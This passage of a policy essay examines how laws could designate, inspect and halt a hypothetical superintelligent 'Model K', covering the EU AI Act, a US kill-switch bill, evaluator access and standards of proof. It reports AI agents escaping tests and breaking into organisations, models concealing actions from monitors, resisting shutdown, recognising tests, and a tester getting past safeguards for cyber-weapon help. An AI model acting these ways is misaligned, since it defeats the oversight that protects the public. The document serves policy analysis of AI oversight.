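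According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months and with new evidence. That wait is tolerable when designation brings extra paperwork and testing, but if designation shut K down, the wait could last longer than K's commercial life.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation on its own initiative, and no qualified alert is publicly known. This is weak evidence about how well the system works, because models above the compute threshold enter the class without a decision and Article 90 has applied only since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 90*).

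A larger gap here is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If K's developer used it only to invent better training methods, the company would have a decent argument that K was still a research model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, which uses a form of designation that leads to shutdown orders. The bill is unrelated to the British amendment of a similar name. Under it, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would redefine "covered technology" and "covered entity" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

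The starting definition, in the draft of 13 July, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and, with its affiliates, earns at least $500 million a year from it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold allows more operations before a system is covered. Revising the threshold every year could correct for this, but it would also give companies a yearly opportunity to lobby, and an American agency that has to consult the public can easily take more than a year over a single rule.

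A covered company would have to be able to stop its system, cut off users and report any "covered incident" within 15 days. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
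- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

If the secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that such an incident has occurred, the secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), so a mistaken order could be reversed. The company may ask the secretary to reconsider, though this doesn't suspend the order, and may go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

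The secretary would have to decide only whether K had done one of these things, not whether it was superintelligent. Computer logs might be enough to decide that, though no log can show that K exceeds human ability in most domains. The weakness is that the secretary would gain the power to act only after K had done one of them. If K did none of them until it could no longer be stopped, the secretary would have had no ground for an earlier order.

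The categories are also uneven. Ten deaths is a high threshold, but an AI agent that hides one trivial action from a monitor would meet the wording on concealment, and a great many agents already in use might meet it too. In practice, the secretary would choose which incidents to pursue.

Events during red-teaming don't count, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so events after agents escaped from a test would probably count. The starting definition would not cover Model K, however, because its developer doesn't offer it to anyone or earn anything from selling it. The secretary might be able to change the definition in the yearly rule.

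### What happened to financial designation

The United States has tried designation before on large companies with strong legal teams. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which is chaired by the Treasury Secretary and includes the heads of the main financial regulators. The council can place a financial company that is not a bank, such as an insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision if trouble at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members in office, of whom there are normally ten. The Treasury Secretary must vote in favor and so has a veto.

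The council designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. The vote on MetLife was nine to one, and the dissenter was the member whom the law requires to have expertise in insurance. Dissenting specialists can be wrong, and the other members knew more about financial crises. Still, a panel on superintelligence could easily divide in the same way, with its few machine-learning researchers outvoted by people who understand the consequences better than the technology.

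MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington overturned the designation. She found that the council had reached its conclusion improperly, not that MetLife was safe. The council's own guidance said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it had assumed the distress and considered only what would follow. It had also refused to weigh what designation would cost MetLife.

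The government abandoned its appeal in 2018. By then the council had released AIG and GE Capital, which had shed more than half its assets. It released Prudential later that year. New guidance in 2019 made designation a last resort. The council reversed that guidance in 2023, but it appears to have designated no such company since 2018.

GE Capital is the encouraging precedent, because the company made itself less dangerous and was released from designation. An AI developer might likewise remove an ability from K to escape designation. MetLife is more worrying. The council designated the company about seventeen months after telling it that it was under serious consideration, and a court overturned the decision fifteen months later. An AI company could replace K several times in that period. The council's defeat also matters for the hope that an AI regulator will keep adapting its tests, because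 a body that changes its method has to acknowledge and explain the change before applying the new method to a company.

A regulator has fewer cases under designation than under licensing, but each is a dispute that it has chosen to start. If a council loses one of these disputes and never starts another, its power to designate has no further practical effect.

### Two interventions in 2026 without a designation law

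On 12 June 2026, before any of these bills had passed, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, wherever they were, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. They stayed offline until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June.

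The legal basis was export control. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explained that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

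Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* set out how poorly the export rules fit AI models. The department cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, but applied it to foreign nationals from everywhere. It also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision establishes that a person who sends a question to a model and reads the reply has received an export. The user never gets the model's weights or code, and the department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit of 23 June challenged the order on this ground. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible, but noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members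 doubted existing law covered it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department did such assessments and cited CAISI. One part of the department therefore assessed the model and another issued the order, with no published standard linking the assessment to the order.

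Export law would also be a clumsy way to stop Model K. It applies most clearly when a foreign employee handles the weights directly. Enforcing it in that case would take some of the developer's researchers off the project, but their American colleagues could keep training K.

The other intervention did reach work inside the laboratories. In December, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request. Reuters' sources said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. He was less sure than Reuters that all of them had stopped.

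The pause has no known public legal basis. The government asked for it, and the companies appear to have agreed. Review under the June executive order is voluntary, and the order gives the NSA no power to compel such a pause. The NSA has since proposed stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

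VandeHei compared the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. Speed and secrecy are attractive when the danger is a method of breaking the world's encryption, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to take such decisions. But the arrangement works only while the companies cooperate. A developer that believed Model K was worth more than the government's goodwill could refuse, and the NSA would then need legal authority to enforce its decision.

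## How the deciding body gets access to unreleased models and company records

Model K doesn't appear on any public leaderboard, because nobody outside the company has used it. A deciding body that relied on published benchmark results would be judging the company's earlier models. AI companies already usually have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, pointed out that a week after the public first tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally to work on famous mathematical problems.

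Companies' published reports give the deciding body only part of the information it needs. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under double and called a higher figure plausible. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who had seen only the public version would have had less reason to open a case.

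### What officials would need to see

The most useful evidence is the model itself, both with and without its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. Testing K with these safeguards shows what an ordinary user could get out of it, while testing it without them comes closer to showing what it can do. The American definition of superintelligence is mostly about ability.

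Officials can learn more from a high score on either test than from a low one, because neither test can prove that K lacks an ability. The testers may not have found the right instructions or given K the right tools. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons why testing a finished model is not enough.

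With K's weights, testers could also retrain K to bring out abilities it doesn't normally display, and study its internal workings. But nobody can read the weights like a document, so officials would need their own engineers and a great deal of computing power, and anyone who stole the weights would have a copy of K. Working on the developer's machines is safer, though testers would then need a way to check that the model they are testing is K.

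Training records show which behaviour the developer rewarded and roughly when an ability appeared. Apollo Research argued that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Compute logs show how large a training run was and when it happened. They help expose runs the developer never declared, especially if officials can compare them with a cloud supplier's records, but they can't show how capable the resulting model is.

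The company's internal evaluations will cover far more than a visiting team could. But the company chose them, and may have dropped those that gave awkward results. Interviews with staff are a partial check, since a researcher may remember a test missing from the official file, but staff can also be loyal to the company, frightened or wrong.

METR had much of this material when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. So a deciding body could see nearly everything about K and still be unsure.

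### What the law could compel

A developer that expects a bad result has little reason to volunteer its unreleased models or records. Legislators have drafted different powers to demand them. S. 2938, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have developers hand material over to the Department of Energy. The EU AI Act uses written requests followed by testing, and the UK bill would use inspections. Only the EU powers are in force.

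| | S. 2938 | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | UK bill, clause 25 (May 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can demand | Code, weights, training data, and details of training and design | Documents and information; access to the model, including source code | Entry to premises, records, explanations, and live testing of any AI system |
| When | On request, from the first steps towards a training run | Documents when needed to check compliance; model access if those fall short or to investigate a systemic risk | At a reasonable time, if certain monitoring duties apply or on reasonable suspicion of an offence |
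| From whom | Developers of advanced AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers, suppliers of computing power and suspected offenders |
| Penalty for refusal | A fine of at least $1 million a day | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |

S. 2938 would apply to a company once it takes steps to start a training run. The company's duty to supply material doesn't depend on releasing the model, although the bill's ban on deployment does. A company that refused would have to pay at least $365 million a year. If it thought the model was worth tens of billions, it might be willing to pay that, but the bill sets no maximum penalty. The bill gives the Energy Secretary no power to enter the laboratory or interview its staff, so officials would have to know what to ask for.

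Developers object that code and weights are their most valuable trade secrets. American law already makes it a crime for federal officials to leak trade secrets they learn in their work, but the government could still use what it learns. S. 2938 contains no clause limiting what the department may do with the material. It also requires the same programme to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". K's developer would be handing its weights to the people planning how the state might take K over. A government may well need such a plan, but a limit on other uses of the material would make companies less inclined to fight every request.

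Handing over weights also creates another copy that could be stolen. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, has long experience guarding secrets, but a second copy still makes theft harder to prevent. The bill allows the secretary to ask for weights but does not require the secretary to do so. It would usually be better to test K on the developer's own machines and demand the weights only if the developer obstructs the tests.

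The European Commission first requests information in writing. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand the technical documents that developers must already keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. It can fine a company for failing to answer or for giving a misleading answer. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. These articles give them no right to enter a building, but the Commission can demand information from a company in San Francisco that sells its models in Europe, whereas a British inspector could not simply enter that company's offices.

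The UK draft is the only one of the three that puts officials inside the laboratory. Clause 25 of ControlAI's text lets inspectors copy records, demand explanations, and operate K themselves or bring in experts to do it. They may also order the developer not to watch or record the tests, except as needed to give technical help, and the developer may not keep or disclose the content of the tests. The order may be hard to enforce, because K would run on the company's servers, which ordinarily log everything a user types. Inspectors would need a separate, sealed set of machines or a way to confirm that logging was off.

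The draft doesn't mention a warrant, which will worry anyone who dislikes officials entering private offices. This is less unusual in Britain than it sounds, since workplace safety inspectors can already enter business premises without one. Clause 25 also excludes private homes and gives no express power to break down a door. But inspectors of an AI laboratory could leave with copies of very valuable commercial data. Requiring a judge's approval would add a few hours in most cases and would force the minister to set out the grounds for suspicion. An exception could cover emergencies, and the minister could meanwhile use another power in the draft to order the company not to delete or alter K.

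The clause on inspections lets the minister act on a suspicion that someone is developing a superintelligence or pursuing one of the forbidden research goals, but it leaves out the separate crime of operating a superintelligence. The company running K will usually also have built it, but a company that had bought or stolen K might not be doing any development, so the minister might have no grounds to inspect it.

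The UK draft protects against government misuse more strongly than S. 2938 does. It allows officials to use what they learn only to carry out the Act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it. On its face, this would stop the Home Office from passing K's hacking techniques to the intelligence services for their own operations. But the draft sets no penalty for breaking the rule, and outsiders would find a breach very hard to detect.

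### Whether EU law covers a model still under test

The Act exempts all research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it leaves research models out of its definition of a general-purpose model. These limits on the EU powers could matter a great deal for K. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other organisations this summer did so during tests. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered these incidents.

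The argument against the Commission is that legislators wrote the exemption for testing, and these were tests. Legislators presumably wanted researchers to be able to build and study a model without first hiring compliance staff.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from the model's development as well as from its sale and use. If a company later sells the model, or already sells a close relative, the Commission can argue that careless testing breached that duty. According to the Act's explanatory text, a developer's own model is exempt if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot may well be essential to it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argued that models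 never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the company had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

The Commission has acted as if it can at least request information. In late August it confirmed that it had sent its first requests to more than thirty providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about matters such as security, external evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU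 AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sources also thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a reading the lawyers questioned.

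The Commission's case for access is probably strongest when a company already sells a version of the model it is testing. It would be weakest for a model like K that the developer never meant to sell, which might also be the most dangerous. A superintelligence law would do better to tie its access powers to training or internal use, as S. 2938 in effect does, than to rely on a court reading an exemption narrowly.

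### Evaluators who stay in the building

All these powers depend on officials knowing when to use them. Amodei's September proposal to give outside evaluators standing, employee-like access would help. The evaluators would work inside each leading company, check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors.

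In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Other evaluations have been much shorter. Leicht complained that evaluators called in after an incident get "all of six days" and must then explain everything they weren't allowed to do.

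Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The company gave six METR employees equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

METR's study of research speed, which ran from August to late October, showed both the value and the limits of this access. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and such redactions may be unavoidable, since the best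 evidence of how fast a laboratory is improving is often a description of how it does it. Public readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the redacted evidence. A deciding body couldn't reasonably do that before ordering K's destruction, so the law would have to give it the unredacted report in confidence.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to researchers. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from rewards.

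Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Under one of these terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This rule protects the company from gossip, but a deciding body would want to hear an employee's warning about K even if it were unconfirmed. An access law could let evaluators pass such a warning to officials at once, even if publication has to wait.

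The arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Leicht wants the government to secure the evaluators' access and call on them when it needs information, but he thinks placing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. Outsiders also have the technical skills and the working relationships with laboratory staff. This argument has considerable merit, although those relationships raise a question about the evaluators' independence. For a finding with criminal consequences, some government scientists would still have to see K for themselves, if only to judge whether the evaluators had done their work properly.

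### Quarterly filings on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes that government examiners continuously supervise the leading developers, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would also require companies to report the extent to which AI is doing their own AI research. This requirement would apply to companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Internal deployment would count in full.

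ARI borrowed its reporting timetable from the rules for companies listed on the American stock market. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that humans review. Companies could add their own estimates of how many hours of researchers' work the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also have to report whether human supervisors could realistically keep up with the volume of work and step in before the AI's output was used.

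These figures would help officials decide where to look, though none would show that K exceeds human ability in most fields. If K's developer had moved most of its research compute to K in a single quarter, and its staff were checking one result in a thousand, an examiner would have good reason to visit. Under the blueprint, a worrying filing can lead to a full examination with access to the company's internal records. Developers would no doubt argue over which changes are material and which work is autonomous, so the regulator would have to define both terms by rule.

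The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get summaries of the safety and oversight figures and a periodic report on the industry as a whole. This addresses most of the concern about trade secrets, because a share of compute reveals much less than a training method. But it still reveals some information, and a government that held every developer's figures would be an attractive target for foreign spies, so ARI would require security strong enough for that threat.

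ARI would punish knowingly false statements but never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone. That promise would be hard to keep under a ban. The UK draft makes automating AI research a crime, so a company that filed an honest quarterly report there could be admitting to an offence. The draft requires the Home Secretary to set up a scheme for people to report accidental results without fear of prosecution, if they took the prescribed precautions. A developer that had deliberately automated its research would not be protected and would have a strong reason to understate its figures.

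## How much evidence is enough, and who must prove what

Officials could test Model K for a month, read every filing its developer made and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent. A law therefore has to set in advance the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be) and the burden of proof (which side must prove the point, and loses if it fails to).

### Four standards of proof

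Reasonable belief is the least demanding standard that matters here. An official needs facts that would lead a sensible person to the same belief, but may act even if that belief could easily be wrong. ControlAI's draft of the UK bill uses this standard for the Home Secretary's suspension notices and emergency directions. For K, a high score on a hacking test and a researcher's account of K working unsupervised for days would probably meet the standard.

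American courts use the substantial evidence standard mostly to review agencies' findings. The Supreme Court described substantial evidence in 1938 as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate". An agency's finding will stand even if another reasonable person could draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Suppose again that K beats human specialists in eleven fields out of twenty, five of them branches of mathematics. An agency that gave a sensible reason for counting those five separately would probably meet this standard, even though a different list of fields would put K below half.

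Civil courts normally decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. Under this standard, the deciding body would have to weigh its own evidence against the developer's, including the developer's argument that mathematics is one field. American agencies often have to meet this standard in formal hearings, and a court then checks only that substantial evidence supported their decision.

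Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges usually refuse to put a percentage on it, though scholars often suggest 90% or 95%. The British and American bills both create serious crimes, so prosecutors would have to meet this standard. If K is superintelligent only when mathematics counts five times, a competent defence lawyer could easily raise a reasonable doubt. The deciding body could therefore lawfully halt K even if prosecutors failed to convict anyone of building it.

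### Who has to prove it

American chemical law long put the burden of proof on the regulator. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the roughly 60,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could show that one posed an unreasonable risk. Over the next forty years the agency used that power against only a handful. A drug company, by contrast, has to prove that its product is safe and effective before selling it.

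The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the best estimate is that an AI system has a 16% chance of being superintelligent. The system keeps running if the regulator must show that the chance is above 50%, but stops if the developer must show that it is below 5%.

There is a good case for putting the burden on the developer, which holds nearly all the evidence and stands to profit from K. But the developer would then have to prove a negative. Another week of testing with better tools might always reveal an ability that earlier tests missed, and a nervous official could keep asking for another week. Unless the law fixed the required tests beforehand, the burden would be impossible to meet.

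A developer could try to meet it with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer divides one broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a reviewer can see which parts are weak. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The claim that K cannot get out of the company's network might rest on its hacking scores, the limits on its connections and the quality of the monitoring.

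The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and review it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people aboard died. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people responsible for it had assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Staff at an AI company could easily make the same assumption about a model they use every day.

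A safety case is also poorly suited to an outright ban. Strong controls might make K acceptably safe to run, but they would not change whether it is superintelligent. If the ban depends on ability, only the parts of the safety case about what K cannot do would help the developer.

### What a positive test is worth

Suppose the deciding body reviews 1,000 systems, of which 20 (2%) are superintelligent. Its test correctly identifies 90% of those, or 18, but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, or 98. Only 18 of the 116 positive results are correct, so a system that tests positive has about a 16% chance of being superintelligent.

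That falls well short of "more likely than not", although many people would treat a positive result from a 90% accurate test as close to proof. A second positive from an equally accurate, independent test would raise the chance to about 62%. But independence is hard to achieve if the tests use similar questions or K hides the same ability from both.

Whether 16% ought to be enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that K is over the line, C the cost of a wrongful halt and M the cost of a missed case. Halting K is a mistake only if K is under the line, so the expected cost of halting is (1 − p) × C. The expected cost of leaving K alone is p × M. Halting is the cheaper choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to a simple rule:

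**halt if p > C / (C + M)**

If missing a superintelligent system is as bad as wrongly halting one that isn't, the bar is 50%, the same as in a civil court. If a missed case is twenty times as bad as a wrongful halt, the bar drops to 1/21, or about 5%, and a single positive test is easily enough to meet it. In criminal law, a wrongful conviction is considered worse than a wrongful acquittal, so the bar is higher. Someone who thinks it is ten times worse should want to be about 91% sure before convicting.

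All the inputs are open to dispute. Nobody has reviewed 1,000 such systems, so the 2% is a guess. If the true share were 0.2%, a positive result would mean a chance of less than 2% that K is superintelligent, which is under the 5% bar. If the share were 10%, the chance would be 50%. Nobody can measure how often a test catches a superintelligence without a known superintelligence to try it on.

The values of C and M are even harder to agree on. K's developer would include in C the lost revenue, the medical discoveries that K might have made and the advantage to a foreign rival. Supporters of a ban would include human extinction in M. Once M is more than about 50 times C, the probability needed to halt a system drops below 2%, and the body should halt every untested system but could still release those that pass the test. Above roughly 440 times, it should halt even systems that pass, because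 about one in 440 of those is still over the threshold. Anyone who believes the ratio is that high should argue for a ban on the whole class of models, since individual findings would not change the decision.

The probability needed to justify an order also depends on what the order does. A month's pause that leaves K's weights intact does far less harm than destroying them, so a lower probability can justify it. A statute could sensibly require reasonable belief for a short pause and a higher standard for anything permanent. Applying "more likely than not" to every order treats wrongly issuing an order and wrongly withholding one as equally bad, though hardly anyone in this debate thinks they are.

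### Nine experts and a vote

The voting rule a panel uses to turn its members' opinions into a decision acts as another standard of proof. Suppose nine experts independently judge whether a system is superintelligent, and each is right 70% of the time, whether or not it is. A simple majority correctly identifies about 90% of superintelligent systems and wrongly flags about 10% of the others. Requiring six votes reduces false alarms to about 2.5%, but the panel then identifies only about 73% of superintelligent systems.

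The last two columns below give the chance that a system is superintelligent if the panel votes that it is, again assuming that 2% of reviewed systems are.

| Votes needed out of nine | True cases caught | False alarms | Chance the panel is right, independent experts | Chance the panel is right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 90% | 10% | 16% | 8% |
| Six | 73% | 2.5% | 37% | 8% |
| Seven | 46% | 0.4% | 69% | 7% |

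Only the seven-vote rule meets the "more likely than not" standard, and it misses more than half of the true cases. Requiring six votes instead of five would prevent about 72 wrongful halts of ordinary models in every 1,000 reviews, but would miss three or four more superintelligences. Under the cost rule, the change is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than about 21 times as bad as a wrongful halt.

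These figures depend heavily on the experts judging independently. Suppose that in half of all reviews the nine experts rely on the same report and all give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. Each expert is as accurate as before, but false alarms under the six-vote rule rise from 2.5% to about 16%, and a panel vote against K now means only an 8% chance that K is over the line. Requiring more votes barely helps, because a misleading report leads all nine experts to the same wrong answer.

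Experts judging K would probably share many errors because they would have few test suites to choose from and would get most of their data from the developer. Some might also have financial ties that biased them in the same direction. The deciding body could reduce these shared errors by giving members different evidence, letting some test K themselves, and recording each vote before discussion.

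### Three American cases on uncertain danger

American courts have had to decide several times whether an agency may act on a danger it cannot fully prove. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged an EPA order to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed such an order if emissions "will endanger" public health. Lead was plainly poisonous, but people also took it in from food, paint and other sources, and the agency could not show that car exhausts alone had made anyone ill.

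The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that danger means a risk of harm, so the agency did not have to wait for harm and could draw conclusions from suspected links, trends and imperfect data. He added that a small risk of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large risk of a small one, which resembles the reasoning behind the cost rule. A statute covering systems that "may endanger" the public would give an AI regulator similar freedom, although courts now defer less to agencies than they did in 1976.

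The Supreme Court was stricter in the Benzene case of 1980 (*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but the agency had little evidence about doses near ten parts per million. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest limit that industry could manage.

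The court struck down the limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that the agency first had to show that the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. The agency did not have to calculate the risk exactly, and could lean towards caution when it interpreted reputable science. It estimated the risk and adopted the same limit again in 1987, seven years after the ruling.

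The decision, usually remembered as a defeat for precaution, also suggests a way around the 16% problem. The plurality applied "more likely than not" to the claim that a significant risk existed, and the risk itself could be very small. Legislators could similarly require the deciding body to show that a system probably has at least, say, a one-in-twenty chance of being superintelligent. The body might well be able to show this about K, even though it could not show that K is probably superintelligent. The choice of what the body must prove may therefore matter more than the standard of proof.

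*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) concerned the agency's choice of remedy. After ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos. Nobody seriously disputed that asbestos kills, but the Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to support its rule with substantial evidence and to choose the least burdensome measure that gave enough protection. The federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out most of the ban because the agency had not properly compared it with milder measures or considered whether the substitutes were dangerous too.

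Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA finished a new ban on one type of asbestos. An AI regulator bound by a similar requirement could prove that K was superintelligent and still lose in court because it had not studied a pause or a restricted licence. Some duty to consider alternatives is reasonable, like the one in the UK draft's rule on emergency directions. But ruling out every milder option for a system as new as K would probably take longer than K's commercial life.

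### What would count as evidence

A statute can list what officials must consider, as American drug law does with eight factors and the EU AI Act does in its annex. But most tests stop being useful near the level of ability in question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers used for years, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A test-taker who gave only correct answers therefore couldn't score much above 93%, so an excellent human and a superintelligence would get about the same mark.

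METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A regulator could use a result like that to show that a model has reached a certain level, but a developer could not use it to show that the model is no more capable than that.

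Researchers can also combine many tests into one score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set the threshold at 155, a regulator that had to prove the model was above it would probably fail, and so would a developer that had to prove it was below. The index compares models with one another, so someone would still have to decide which score corresponds to exceeding human ability.

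Achievements outside tests may be more persuasive. If K proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, other mathematicians could check the proof, and nobody would need to argue about which humans to compare K with. But the proof would settle the question in only one of the twenty fields.

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, argued in 2025 that evaluations of AI abilities were not on track to play the role policymakers expect of them. Models also often show signs of recognizing that they are being tested, which makes the results weaker evidence. The agency or panel would have to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence and check that they did not all share the same flaw.

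### OpenAI's proposed limits and the dispute over perplexity

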